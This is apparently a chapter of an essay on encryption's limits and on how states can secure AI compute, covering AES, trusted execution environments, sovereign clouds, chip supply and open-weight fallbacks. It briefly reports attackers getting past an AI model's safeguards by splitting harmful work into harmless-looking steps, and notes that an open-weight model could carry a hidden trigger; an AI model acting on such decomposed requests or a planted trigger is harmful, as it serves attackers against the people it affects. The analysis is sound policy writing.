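The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects most stored files and internet traffic, uses keys of at least 128 bits. Each bit is 0 or 1, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose an attacker has a billion machines that each try a billion keys a second, which makes 10¹⁸ guesses a second. On average the right key turns up halfway through the search, after

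(3.4 × 10³⁸) ÷ 2 ÷ 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ seconds.

That is about 5 trillion years, or nearly 400 times the age of the universe.

Each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the user's. The Data Encryption Standard, which AES replaced, had 56-bit keys, and the same attacker would find one in less than a twentieth of a second. MIT Technology Review (2002) reported that AES was many times faster than its predecessor and about 4 × 10²¹ times as secure, which is roughly how many times more possible keys it has.

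All this assumes that the attacker has to guess the key. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way to break AES. The only evidence that there isn't one is that mathematicians have attacked AES in public since the late 1990s and found nothing that helps much in practice. Assange's claim that the universe "believes in encryption" goes further than that evidence. The one-time pad is provably unbreakable, but it needs a random key as long as all the messages put together, which is too cumbersome for most purposes.

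AES also requires both sides to have the same key, which is hard to arrange between strangers. Public-key encryption solves this by letting anyone encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, while only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it. Web browsers use this method to agree on a shared key with a site they have never contacted.

A large quantum computer would break the most widely used public-key methods, because it could quickly solve the problems they rely on, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. In 2019 the Google researcher Craig Gidney and a colleague estimated that such a computer would need 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2025 Gidney had cut the estimate to under a million, still far more than any machine then had. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, the US government has begun to move to algorithms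 that should resist quantum attack. Delay is risky because a spy agency can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a computer exists. A small state that moved late could have decades of diplomatic cables exposed at once.

AES is much safer from quantum computers. The best known quantum search would need about 2⁶⁴ steps to find a 128-bit key. At a million steps a second, that would take over half a million years, and sharing the job among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster. Anyone who wants a larger safety margin can use 256-bit keys.

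AI might find a mathematical shortcut for breaking encryption, since models have become much better at mathematics. But no public result up to late 2026 appears to have broken or seriously weakened a standard cipher in this way. In 2019 the cryptographer Aron Gohr used neural networks to improve attacks on Speck, a small cipher designed by the US National Security Agency, but only on a version with 11 of its 22 rounds of scrambling. Researchers at Meta have trained models to solve the kind of mathematical problem that the new quantum-resistant methods rely on, though with simpler keys than those methods use. A Swedish team used deep learning to extract secrets from a chip running one of these methods, but it worked from measurements of the chip's power consumption and did not weaken the underlying mathematics.

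The public record is only limited evidence that no shortcut for breaking encryption exists, because a government that found one would probably hide it. British intelligence invented public-key encryption in 1973 and did not admit this until 1997.

### Data in storage, in transit and in use

Disk encryption protects stored data, at least while the computer is off. Once the owner has typed the password, the key is in the machine's memory. Most websites encrypt data in transit. WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys, so the company that runs the service cannot read the messages. Garfinkel estimates that end-to-end encryption may have gained more than a billion users in 2016.

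Data in use are much harder to protect, because a processor normally has to decrypt data before it can calculate with them. When someone sends a question to an AI model in the cloud, the connection is encrypted, but the company running the model has to decrypt the question to process it. End-to-end encryption does not prevent this, because the company is the recipient.

### Trusted execution environments

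A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that hides its contents from the rest of the computer, including the owner's software. *The Transformer and the Hash* relies on this technology for its digital Switzerland.

1. The data centre loads a program into the protected area, and the chip computes a short fingerprint of it.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
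3. The user's computer checks the signature, and checks that the fingerprint matches the program the user wants to run.
4. Only then does the user's computer send the data, which the chip decrypts inside the protected area.

The arrangement hides both the question and the answer from the data centre's staff, with little loss of speed. In 2024, engineers at Phala, a company that sells such services, tested language models on Nvidia's H100 chip and found that the protection slowed typical requests by less than 7 per cent and the largest models hardly at all.

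The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and that the program has no flaw that leaks data. Researchers have repeatedly broken these environments. In 2018 an attack called Foreshadow extracted secret keys from Intel's version by exploiting the way processors run instructions ahead of time, and Intel had to issue fixes. In 2025 several teams broke in by fitting a small device between the processor and its memory. One such device, Battering RAM, cost about $50. Another attack, TEE.fail, used equipment costing less than $1,000, worked on newer Intel and AMD processors, and let the researchers fake the proof that an AI job on Nvidia's chips was running under protection.

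Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the protection to withstand physical attacks. That limit is reasonable if the user fears hackers or a dishonest employee, but it is a serious weakness if the threat is the data centre's owner, who can open the machine, or a government that can order the owner to open it.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer perform calculations on encrypted data without decrypting them. The user encrypts the data, a data centre does the calculations without being able to read them, and the user decrypts the result.

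A toy version of RSA, an old public-key cipher, shows how this is possible. To encrypt a number, cube it, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. This turns 3 into 27 and 5 into 26. Someone who sees only 27 and 26 can multiply them, giving 702, and divide by 33, which leaves 9. To decrypt, the owner raises 9 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 15. This is 3 × 5, although whoever did the multiplication never saw the 3, the 5 or the 15. (Real keys are hundreds of digits long, since anyone could break this one by trying every number.)

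RSA allows multiplication on encrypted data but not addition. In 2009 the computer scientist Craig Gentry found the first fully homomorphic scheme, which allows both and therefore any computation. But it is slow, because each operation adds a little random noise to the encrypted data, and the computer has to keep reducing the noise before it makes the answer unrecoverable.

Garfinkel cites a 2014 figure of no more than about 50 encrypted multiplications a second on a moderately powerful computer. At that speed, a language model with 7 billion weights would take over four years to produce one short piece of a word, which requires roughly 7 billion multiplications. Newer schemes work on thousands of numbers at once and run on better chips. In 2024, researchers reported that a system called THOR ran BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on an encrypted passage of about a hundred words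 in 10 minutes. Without encryption this takes a few thousandths of a second, so encryption still made the model around 100,000 times slower. Later systems are probably faster, but a government could not have run a frontier model this way for everyday work.

The main advantage of this method is that the user does not have to trust the chip or its owner to keep the data secret. The owner could still run a cheaper model than promised or return nonsense, and checking the computation requires further cryptography, which is also slow. For now, a ministry that wants to hide its questions from everyone abroad is better off running an open-weight model on its own computers, even if that model is weaker.

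### Who holds the keys to a sovereign cloud

Large cloud companies sell governments a "sovereign cloud", which usually means that the data stay in the country and are subject to local rules. How well this protects the data depends on who controls the encryption keys. If the provider holds the keys, it can read the data and hand the data to anyone who can compel it to. If the customer creates the keys but stores them in the provider's system, the provider may still be able to use them. If the customer keeps the keys on its own equipment, the provider cannot read the files it stores, but the customer has to release a key whenever it wants the cloud to process those files.

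The CLOUD Act, an American law passed in 2018, made this question urgent in Europe. Microsoft had refused to give American investigators emails that it stored in Ireland, and the case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the matter by passing the act. A provider subject to American jurisdiction must now produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, and the provider can challenge some orders in court. The act doesn't require a company to decrypt data if it doesn't have the key.

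In June 2025 a committee of the French Senate asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without France's agreement. He said he could not, and added that it had never happened. *Sovereign Compute*, an essay by the founder of a computing company, treats the testimony as the end of the "polite fiction" that data stored in Paris or Frankfurt were safely under European law.

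That is a fair reading of the law, but the testimony is not evidence that Washington has taken French data. The testimony also matters less for an archive to which only the French government has the key, since Microsoft could hand over only unreadable data. Holding the key protects the users of an AI service much less, because the model has to process their questions in readable form. Some French services go further. Orange and Capgemini, for example, set up Bleu to run Microsoft's software in data centres that Microsoft does not operate. This makes the data harder for an American court to obtain, but Bleu still needs Microsoft's updates.

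### How to get round a cipher

An opponent seldom needs to break encryption to read a message. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review stresses that cryptography cannot secure computers by itself. Messages have to be readable on the users' screens, so spyware on a phone can copy them, and AI is making such break-ins cheaper. Users can also expose messages by mistake. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed an attack on Yemen in a Signal group to which one of them had accidentally added a journalist, who received the plans even though the encryption worked.

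Even a good cipher usually leaves metadata visible, such as who contacted whom, when, from where and for how long. To connect a call, a telephone company needs to know where the phone is. An army that encrypts every order can still reveal an attack by sending far more messages than usual. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that an eavesdropper could often tell from the size and timing of encrypted packets whether a chatbot conversation was about a chosen topic. Garfinkel mentions experimental messaging systems, such as Vuvuzela from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that hide metadata too. These systems generally have to send dummy messages or delay real ones, which makes them slower and more expensive.

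Encryption's most important limit is that it cannot make anyone provide a service. Assange's organisation, WikiLeaks, faced this problem after it published secret American diplomatic cables. Amazon removed the WikiLeaks site from its servers on 1 December 2010, and the next day a company that directed visitors to the site's address stopped doing so. Visa, MasterCard and PayPal then blocked donations, under what Assange describes as unofficial pressure from the US government.

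WikiLeaks survived because it could operate without these companies. Thousands of supporters hosted copies of the site on their own computers, and according to Garfinkel others donated tens of thousands of dollars in bitcoin. Documents cost almost nothing to copy and host elsewhere, but a frontier model needs many expensive chips, as well as weights that its developer keeps secret. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 could not have kept it by encrypting their data, and no number of volunteers with laptops could have replaced it. Vendrov accepts that a data centre's owner can install a physical backdoor or refuse to run a program, and concludes that people will still need contract law, a free press and rules about who may enter the building.

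### Secrecy that shelters abuse

Encryption that protects people from a tyrant also protects criminals from the police. Criminals already use it to share images of child abuse and to lock hospitals' and governments' files for ransom, as they did in Costa Rica. Encryption can also hide misuse of AI. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign because it could see what the attackers asked its model to do. If they had used a fully encrypted service, the company would have had little chance of noticing. A more speculative worry is that someone could one day create digital minds capable of suffering and torture them inside an encrypted computation, where nobody else could detect it.

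Some governments want "exceptional access", which would require companies to let investigators read encrypted data under certain legal conditions. Opponents reply that creating a way in for the police weakens everyone's security, because others will find it. They can cite a 2024 case in which American officials said that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of several phone companies and reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Exceptional access can also reduce honest users' protection without reducing that of determined criminals. When Britain ordered Apple in 2025 to provide access to encrypted backups, Apple withdrew the feature from British users, but anyone could still install other encryption software.

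Defenders of encryption also argue that investigators have other evidence, such as metadata, informants and seized phones. Garfinkel suggests that newer cryptography could even help investigators. Homomorphic encryption might let an agency search a company's records for signs of a particular crime without seeing anything else. A zero-knowledge proof lets a person prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review mentions using such proofs to verify numbers of tactical nuclear warheads. These methods work when the other party agrees to take part, so they would do little about somebody who secretly runs harmful software on his own machines.

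On balance, defenders of encryption have the better case for private messages. Their case is weaker for powerful AI, because a model can carry out an attack that a message could only describe. A possible compromise is to run the provider's safety filter inside the trusted execution environment along with the model. The filter could refuse dangerous requests without showing ordinary ones to the company, and users could check exactly what it reported. But it would stop only the kinds of abuse its designers had thought of, and the attackers who misused Anthropic's model got past its safeguards by making each step look harmless.

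### What each kind of user can expect

Encryption protects individuals mainly by making it expensive to spy on everyone at once. Suppose breaking into one phone costs a government €10,000. It can watch 100 dissidents for €1 million, but watching 10 million citizens would cost €100 billion. If AI cut the price to €100 a phone, watching all 10 million would cost €1 billion, which a rich police state could afford. An individual's safety therefore depends partly on the price of break-ins, which AI is lowering.

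Encryption protects a person much less once the state has singled him out. Officers can beat the password out of him, and even a government that respects the law can punish him for withholding it. In Britain, refusing a lawful demand for a key can lead to up to two years in prison, or up to five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

A small community can make coercion harder by dividing a key among its members, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member gets one point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height, but any two points determine the line and therefore the key. To require three members instead of two, the community can use a curve that takes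 three points to determine.

If five members each have a full copy of the key, and an opponent has a 30 per cent chance of forcing it out of any one of them, the chance that at least one gives it up is 83 per cent. If the key is split so that three of the five are needed to recover it, the chance falls to 16 per cent. This assumes that the opponent's success with one member doesn't affect the others, which is more likely if they live in different countries. However, the community loses its records if three members die or disappear. Even if all of this works, it protects only the community's membership lists, plans and perhaps some of its money. A government that knows where the members live can still evict them or cut off their electricity.

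A state can use encryption better than the individuals whom the cypherpunks wanted to free, because it has guards and courts to protect the people who hold its keys. But small states have often bought their cipher machines abroad, and many chose a Swiss company, Crypto AG. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* reports that from 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, rigged the machines so that they could read the messages. More than 120 countries were customers. SpaceWar lists Iran, India, Pakistan and South American governments among them. During the Falklands War of 1982, the United States gave Britain intelligence from Argentina's machines.

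In the essay reprinted by TRANSCEND Media Service, Assange warned that companies close to American intelligence were selling Latin American governments deliberately broken encryption devices. He was right about the practice, though the full story came out only in 2020, after reporters obtained a 96-page CIA history that the National Security Archive describes. The buyers could not check what was inside the machines. A state today can use AES, a cipher designed by two Belgians and open to anyone's inspection. But it needs its own cryptographers to make sure its equipment uses AES properly, and it probably still has to buy the chips from abroad.

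Good encryption lets a small state keep its negotiating positions, its agents' names and its military orders secret from a much larger one. This helps the small state fight and bargain. If it has nuclear weapons, encryption also helps ensure that an order to retaliate reaches the right people and that nobody can forge one. Encryption does not stop an army at the border, and it may not give a state permanent control of a machine that somebody else possesses, such as the Soviet missiles left in Ukraine.

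## What control of computing resources gives a state

A government that has its own chips and its own copy of a model can keep using AI after a foreign supplier refuses to serve it. Encryption protects data but cannot keep a service running. However, chips break, software needs updates and machines need maintenance, and a government that owns a data centre can still depend on foreigners for much of this work.

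### Where the chips are

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, use three measures of who has compute: how much of it is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. An Amazon data centre in Frankfurt full of Nvidia chips is German by the first measure and American by the other two.

Three Oxford-affiliated researchers checked where nine cloud companies, which together held about 70 per cent of the market, offered AI chips for rent. They found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* (ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives 33). American companies ran 87 AI hubs worldwide, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Nearly all the chips came from Nvidia.

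*Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier study by the same team, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, explains why governments care whether compute is on their territory. A state can regulate what people do with machines inside its borders, so hosting compute gives it some say over AI even if it owns none of the machines. In Krasner's terms, this adds to its domestic sovereignty, but it does not help if a foreign owner switches the machines off.

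Counting sites also gives a room with a few thousand chips the same weight as a campus with hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two sites built by Amazon and Anthropic held 1.3 million of Amazon's own chips in January 2026. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power needed for frontier AI, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The data are from June 2025, so the figure is somewhat old.

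### What keeps running after a refusal

An AI service has several layers, and a foreign supplier can refuse at any of them. The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Layer | Effect of a foreign refusal | How long the service lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Installed chips work, but the owner cannot replace those that fail | Several years, with shrinking capacity |
| Data centre | A site with local operators carries on, but a foreign operator can lock everyone out | Years with local operators, hours without |
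| Power | None if the grid and its fuel are domestic | Indefinitely, or a few days on stored diesel |
| Cloud software | The provider closes the account | Hours |
| Weights | A saved copy still works, but access through the developer's service ends | Indefinitely with a copy, hours without |
| Staff | Foreign engineers go home | Until the first serious fault that nobody local can fix |

Of the computing resources AI needs, chips are the hardest for a country to supply for itself. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, note that American firms design most advanced AI chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Those factories need machines from ASML, a Dutch company, so even the United States could not make its best chips alone. A country that is refused new chips can still use the ones it already has.

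If deliveries stopped, the chips a state already had would fail fairly slowly. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained a model on 16,384 Nvidia chips for 54 days, and that faults in the chips or their memory had interrupted the work 220 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the annual loss would be about 9 per cent. The real rate is probably lower, since some faults go away after a restart. Even at 9 per cent, about three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years (0.91³ ≈ 0.75). A government that wanted full capacity for three years without deliveries could buy a third more chips than it needed and store the extras.

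Software is a more urgent problem. If a supplier refuses to serve a ministry, the programs the ministry runs itself keep working, but the updates stop. AI models can now find flaws in old code cheaply, so a system that went six months without security fixes would be an easy target.

A government could also seize a foreign company's data centre on its own soil. It would have the machines, but the company might still control the passwords and management software from abroad. Ukraine was in a similar position after the Soviet Union collapsed, when it had Soviet nuclear missiles on its territory but Moscow controlled the launch codes.

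A state needs skilled staff for as long as it uses a model. Singh and Sengupta point out that a model can gradually slip out of national control as updates and links to outside services add foreign dependencies, so staff have to test each new version and decide whether to install it. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of independent testing and a supply of people who can run and adapt models at tens of millions of dollars a year. That is cheap compared with chips, but a state cannot quickly gain experienced engineers through spending alone.

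### Running a model and training one

Running a frontier model takes far fewer chips than building one and is enough for most of a government's purposes. Governments that worry about dependence still often talk about building their own.

Suppose 100,000 officials each use 2 million tokens a day. A token is a word or part of a word, and 2 million is heavy use, as if each official had AI agents reading and writing documents all day. Together they use 200 billion tokens a day, or

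200,000,000,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 2.3 million tokens a second.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published figures in early 2025 that allow a conversion into chips. Over one day its service read about 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, using about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips on average. That comes to roughly 5,000 tokens a second for each chip, so the officials would need about 470. If they did all their work in eight hours, the peak would be three times as high and they would need about 1,400. (More than half of what DeepSeek's models read was repeated text, for which the service could reuse earlier calculations. A ministry whose documents repeat less would need more chips.)

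Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit for frontier AI in 2026. Such a cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The officials need 1,400 chips, about one-seventieth as many, which would cost $42 million to $70 million at the same price per chip.

The 1,400 chips would also need very little power. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 1,024 similar chips need 1.6 to 2.4 megawatts, depending on how efficient the building is. For 1,400 chips, that would be 2.1 to 3.2 megawatts, less than the about 5 megawatts that Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, already draws.

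A bigger model would cost more. DeepSeek's model had 671 billion weights, and Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. If the number of chips needed grew in proportion, the officials would need nearly 6,000 chips, costing roughly $180 million to $300 million. Many small states could afford that, especially if they started with fewer officials.

Training is much harder. A run that took 100,000 chips three months would take 1,400 chips almost 18 years. Matching the largest training runs also gets harder each year, because their hardware and energy costs have increased about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

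But a small cluster can train a respectable model, though one some way behind the latest American and Chinese models. CNAS reports that a consortium led by SK Telecom trained a Korean model with 519 billion weights on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips in about 73 days, then published the weights. So a government that bought enough chips for its officials' use could also train its own model, if it could spare the chips for a few months.

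### What sovereign AI programmes have bought

CNAS's index of sovereign AI projects grew from one project in January 2023 to about 185, in 67 countries, by mid-2026, according to its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). CNAS counts a project as sovereign AI if a government backs it with substantial public money and ties it to national interests. Countries new to the index in 2026 included Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea.

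The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment governments have disclosed, though the totals combine announced funding with money already spent. More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre only shifts a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

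*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study of the sellers in this market, found that the sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI give governments more control over where their data are and how models run, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on those companies. Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories", or ready-made data centres, in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue, so the company has a strong financial interest in telling every country that it needs its own AI.

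Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. The promise should reassure European customers, but it also implies that the companies could receive such an order.

Abu Dhabi shows what a rich government can get. CNAS lists its sovereign AI cloud at $3.54 billion. The cloud has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about three times the number estimated above for 100,000 officials, and is meant to keep government data inside the emirate. But Oracle, an American company, operates it. A much larger campus planned for the UAE would draw 5 gigawatts. To get American technology for that campus, the UAE accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Krasner would call this a contract, and the UAE presumably thought it was a good one, but the country gave up some freedom in foreign policy to get more control over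 its computing.

Europe has a harder task because it wants to replace more. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion through its InvestAI programme, part of it for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. In 2025 the European Commission set a goal to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. To help meet it, the Commission planned a technology-sovereignty package built around a law on cloud and AI development and a second Chips Act.

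Estimates of what full independence would cost Europe differ widely. Supporters of EuroStack, a plan for a European version of every layer of digital technology, put it at about €300 billion over ten years, while Chamber of Progress, an American industry group, puts it above €5 trillion. Both groups have reasons to favour their own estimates. European industry also pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry does, which raises annual operating costs.

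### The case for the programmes

Some governments are probably wasting their money, but there are better arguments for the programmes than the slogans used to promote them.

A model can be useful without being among the best. Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, from scratch. Apertus is well behind the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. The canton can translate these documents without relying on a foreign provider.

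A fallback reduces a supplier's power even before the fallback is used. In the earlier example of a cut-off, the country no longer had to give in to a foreign threat because it could run a weaker model on its own computers. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States let the whole world use GPS but kept the ability to deny access in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been a US ally for decades.

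Refusing foreign AI is also risky. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that countries that fail to use AI widely may become less competitive and eventually lose some sovereignty to those that do. A government that waited to use AI until it had its own might remain independent but be badly run.

A finance ministry therefore has to decide where the next €100 million would do most good. Singh and Sengupta offer a simple model. They assume that spending x on one layer gives a capacity of

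1 − e^(−ax),

where a higher a means that the country uses the money better. If a is 1 for every €100 million, the first €100 million brings a layer to 63 per cent of its full capacity, the second adds 23 points and the third only 9. A government should therefore move money to another layer once the returns fall, instead of putting everything into chips.

The weight the model gives each layer is a political judgement, and the curve isn't based on data. The model also mostly adds the layers together, so a lot of chips could make up for having hardly any data. In real systems, they would do so less well. Still, the advice looks sound given that 80 per cent of new government projects in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure and only 5 per cent were for data.

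### Chips that report where they are, or stop working

A buyer normally assumes that nobody else can control a chip after delivery. Some American politicians and researchers want to change this for exported AI chips.

The main reason to check the location of advanced chips is that it could catch some smuggling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cites a very uncertain estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite export controls.

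1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. If a chip sold to Malaysia cannot answer a server in Singapore that quickly, it might be in another country or just have a slow connection.

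Export rules let the US government block a sale of advanced chips or attach conditions to it, but they give it little physical control over a chip once the buyer has it. In May 2025, when no American law required location checks on exported advanced chips, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department six months to require them. Later that year Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could help customers track where their chips were.

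Disabling a chip remotely would require a mechanism beyond a location check, and there are two ways to build one. The chip could shut down when it receives a remote command, which its owner could block by disconnecting it from the internet. Or it could stop working unless its authorization is renewed every few weeks. The second design should worry a government buying chips much more, because disconnecting the chip would make it stop.

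Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any, after Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain itself. It argued that hackers could also use such a switch. This is a fair point, since a single stolen key might shut down hospitals in dozens of countries. But remote shutdown is plausible. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had told Dutch officials it could remotely disable its chip-making machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

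Few buyers can inspect a chip with tens of billions of transistors well enough to rule out a hidden switch. They are in much the same position as the governments that bought cipher machines from Crypto AG. The best reason to believe Nvidia is that foreign customers would have a strong incentive to buy elsewhere if anyone found a switch.

### Data centres as targets

In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon advised customers in the region to move their work elsewhere. Cloud companies normally spread their machines over several groups of buildings in each region, so that customers' services can keep running if one group has a fire or a power cut. This gives much less protection against an enemy who attacks several groups at once.

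The strikes complicate the case for keeping data at home. Customers barred by law from sending data abroad could not simply follow Amazon's advice. Ukraine had faced the same problem in February 2022. A week before Russia invaded, its parliament allowed government data to be moved to foreign clouds, and officials hurried to copy the data abroad. One of Russia's early missile strikes hit a government data centre, according to Microsoft, which was helping with the move.

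A government should keep its systems at home if it fears that its supplier will cut it off, and keep copies abroad if it fears missile attacks. Many governments have reason to fear both. They can easily copy model weights and records and store them in a friendly state, but duplicating chips is more expensive.

A campus that draws 5 gigawatts is impossible to hide and hard to defend. The 1,400 chips in the example need about as much power as a large hospital, and a government could divide them among a dozen ordinary basements. Cooling and maintaining each basement separately would cost more, but an enemy would have to find and destroy them all, as with scattered nuclear launchers. Scattering works much better for running models than for training them, because chips that train a large model together need very fast connections.

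### How good the open-weight fallback is

A country with chips also needs a model to run on them. For most countries this means an open-weight model, and until recently those were clearly worse than the best closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski think Kimi K3 changed this for general work, although it remained weaker than the best closed models at cyber tasks. Its developer, Moonshot, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips working together, so a minimal installation would cost $2 million to $3 million at the prices above.

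Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. Governments have been slow to adopt Chinese models for national projects, and Meta's Llama is still the most common base model in the CNAS index. But Alibaba's Qwen now appears in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE.

A model's Chinese origin matters less if the country using it runs it itself. The Little Tech Association, writing to the US government in July 2026 for 179 founders and member companies, distinguished between a service run by a company in a hostile country and weights that anyone can host domestically. A ministry that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't have to send its questions to anyone else. But the model could still have a political slant or a hidden trigger that its developer trained into it.

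States could also lose access to new models. China could forbid its companies to publish their best models, for example if somebody used them to attack Chinese interests. The United States could restrict its own companies and its allies from using Chinese models, and it was considering restrictions, according to reports in July 2026. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement in support of open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, with enough chips to run them, because a download site can close as easily as any other service.

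A stored model falls behind as rival models improve. This would matter most in cyber defence, where being a year behind the attackers is dangerous, and much less for translating letters or sorting applications. A country could eventually train a replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 12,500 in two years. That is still too many for most small states, but several of them could do it together.

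### Sharing chips and negotiating access

Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* recommends that countries other than the United States and China pool enough compute to make their dependence reversible, without trying to copy every layer. It argues that AI rules have little effect if a government has no alternative to a supplier that ignores them. The EU's gigafactories would be the largest attempt to pool compute this way. India also has a UAE-funded supercomputer that uses American chips.

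Pooling chips works well for training, because members can take turns, but less well as insurance against a supplier cutting off access. Suppose five countries each need 1,400 chips in an emergency. If their emergencies come at different times, they can share one set of 1,400. If a supplier cuts off all five on the same day, they need 7,000 in total, so sharing barely reduces the number of chips they need.

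They also have to trust whoever hosts the machines. In March 2020, when masks were scarce, Germany and France restricted exports of protective equipment even to other EU members. A host could restrict access to chips in the same way. The city leagues that tried to share the cost of defence had similar problems. Members of a pool need to agree on who gets priority before a crisis, and they probably need machines in more than one member country.

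Other governments may prefer to negotiate. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest they ask producer states for advance consultation, exemptions for allies, compensation for broken promises, and published rules on when access can end. The US government has some reason to listen. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes a programme, open to applications since April 2026, that helps American companies sell complete packages of AI technology abroad, and warns that the programme's success may depend on how well it meets buyers' demands for sovereignty. After the June 2026 directive, buyers would be sensible to ask for these terms in writing.

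A written promise to a state is reliable only to the extent that breaking it would hurt whoever made it. The Budapest Memorandum, for example, did not protect Ukraine. The Netherlands is better placed because American chip designers depend on factories that use machines from the Dutch company ASML. But if the Dutch government withheld those machines, Europe would run short of chips too, which makes the threat harder to carry out. A state with nothing comparable to offer would have to rely on its alliance or on having other suppliers.

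Perhaps for this reason, most recent studies recommend accepting dependence and managing it. Brookings (2026), another Washington think tank, calls this "managed interdependence": a government lists what it depends on at each layer, finds more than one supplier where it can, and insists on standards that let it move its work between them. CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains* likewise predicts that most countries will end up with a mixture of domestic and foreign technology, and notes that foreign suppliers could still restrict or revoke access. The approach is sensible, but governments can use it as an excuse for doing very little. A useful test is whether a ministry has ever switched to its fallback for a day to find out what stops working.

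### What happened when states took over their oil

Many governments have tried to take control of resources that foreign companies ran. In the first half of the twentieth century, British and American companies pumped most of the Middle East's oil under concessions, which gave them exclusive rights over large areas in return for payments to the government. Yew and colleagues think the way companies now sell sovereign AI resembles this. The Iraq Petroleum Company was entirely foreign-owned despite its name. Aramco, then an American company, told the Saudis it was their partner in building a modern nation, and Nvidia now talks to governments about partnership in similar terms.

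When Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, it gained legal ownership of the wells and one of the largest refineries in the world, but it could not profit from them. British technicians left, Britain organised a boycott, and few tankers would carry the oil. Exports almost stopped, and production fell from more than 240 million barrels in 1950 to about 10 million in 1952. In 1953, a coup backed by Britain and the United States overthrew the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and foreign companies soon ran the industry again.

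Saudi Arabia moved more slowly. It bought a quarter of Aramco in 1973 and the rest by 1980, and kept many of the foreign staff while Saudis learned their jobs. It has run its own oil industry ever since, and the oil has given it considerable influence over much stronger countries. So ownership did bring autonomy once the owner could also operate the equipment and sell the product.

Even then, Yew and colleagues note, oil-producing countries remained partly dependent because they mostly learned to use particular companies' machines, while the research and engineering stayed abroad. They see the same risk in training programmes that teach local engineers to work with Nvidia's tools. Nvidia's software for building models is partly free, but using it in a working service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 a year for each chip. At that price, licences for the 1,400 chips above would cost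 $6.3 million a year, paid to the company that sold the chips. Yew and colleagues suggest judging a supplier by whether it leaves behind skills that also work with other companies' products.

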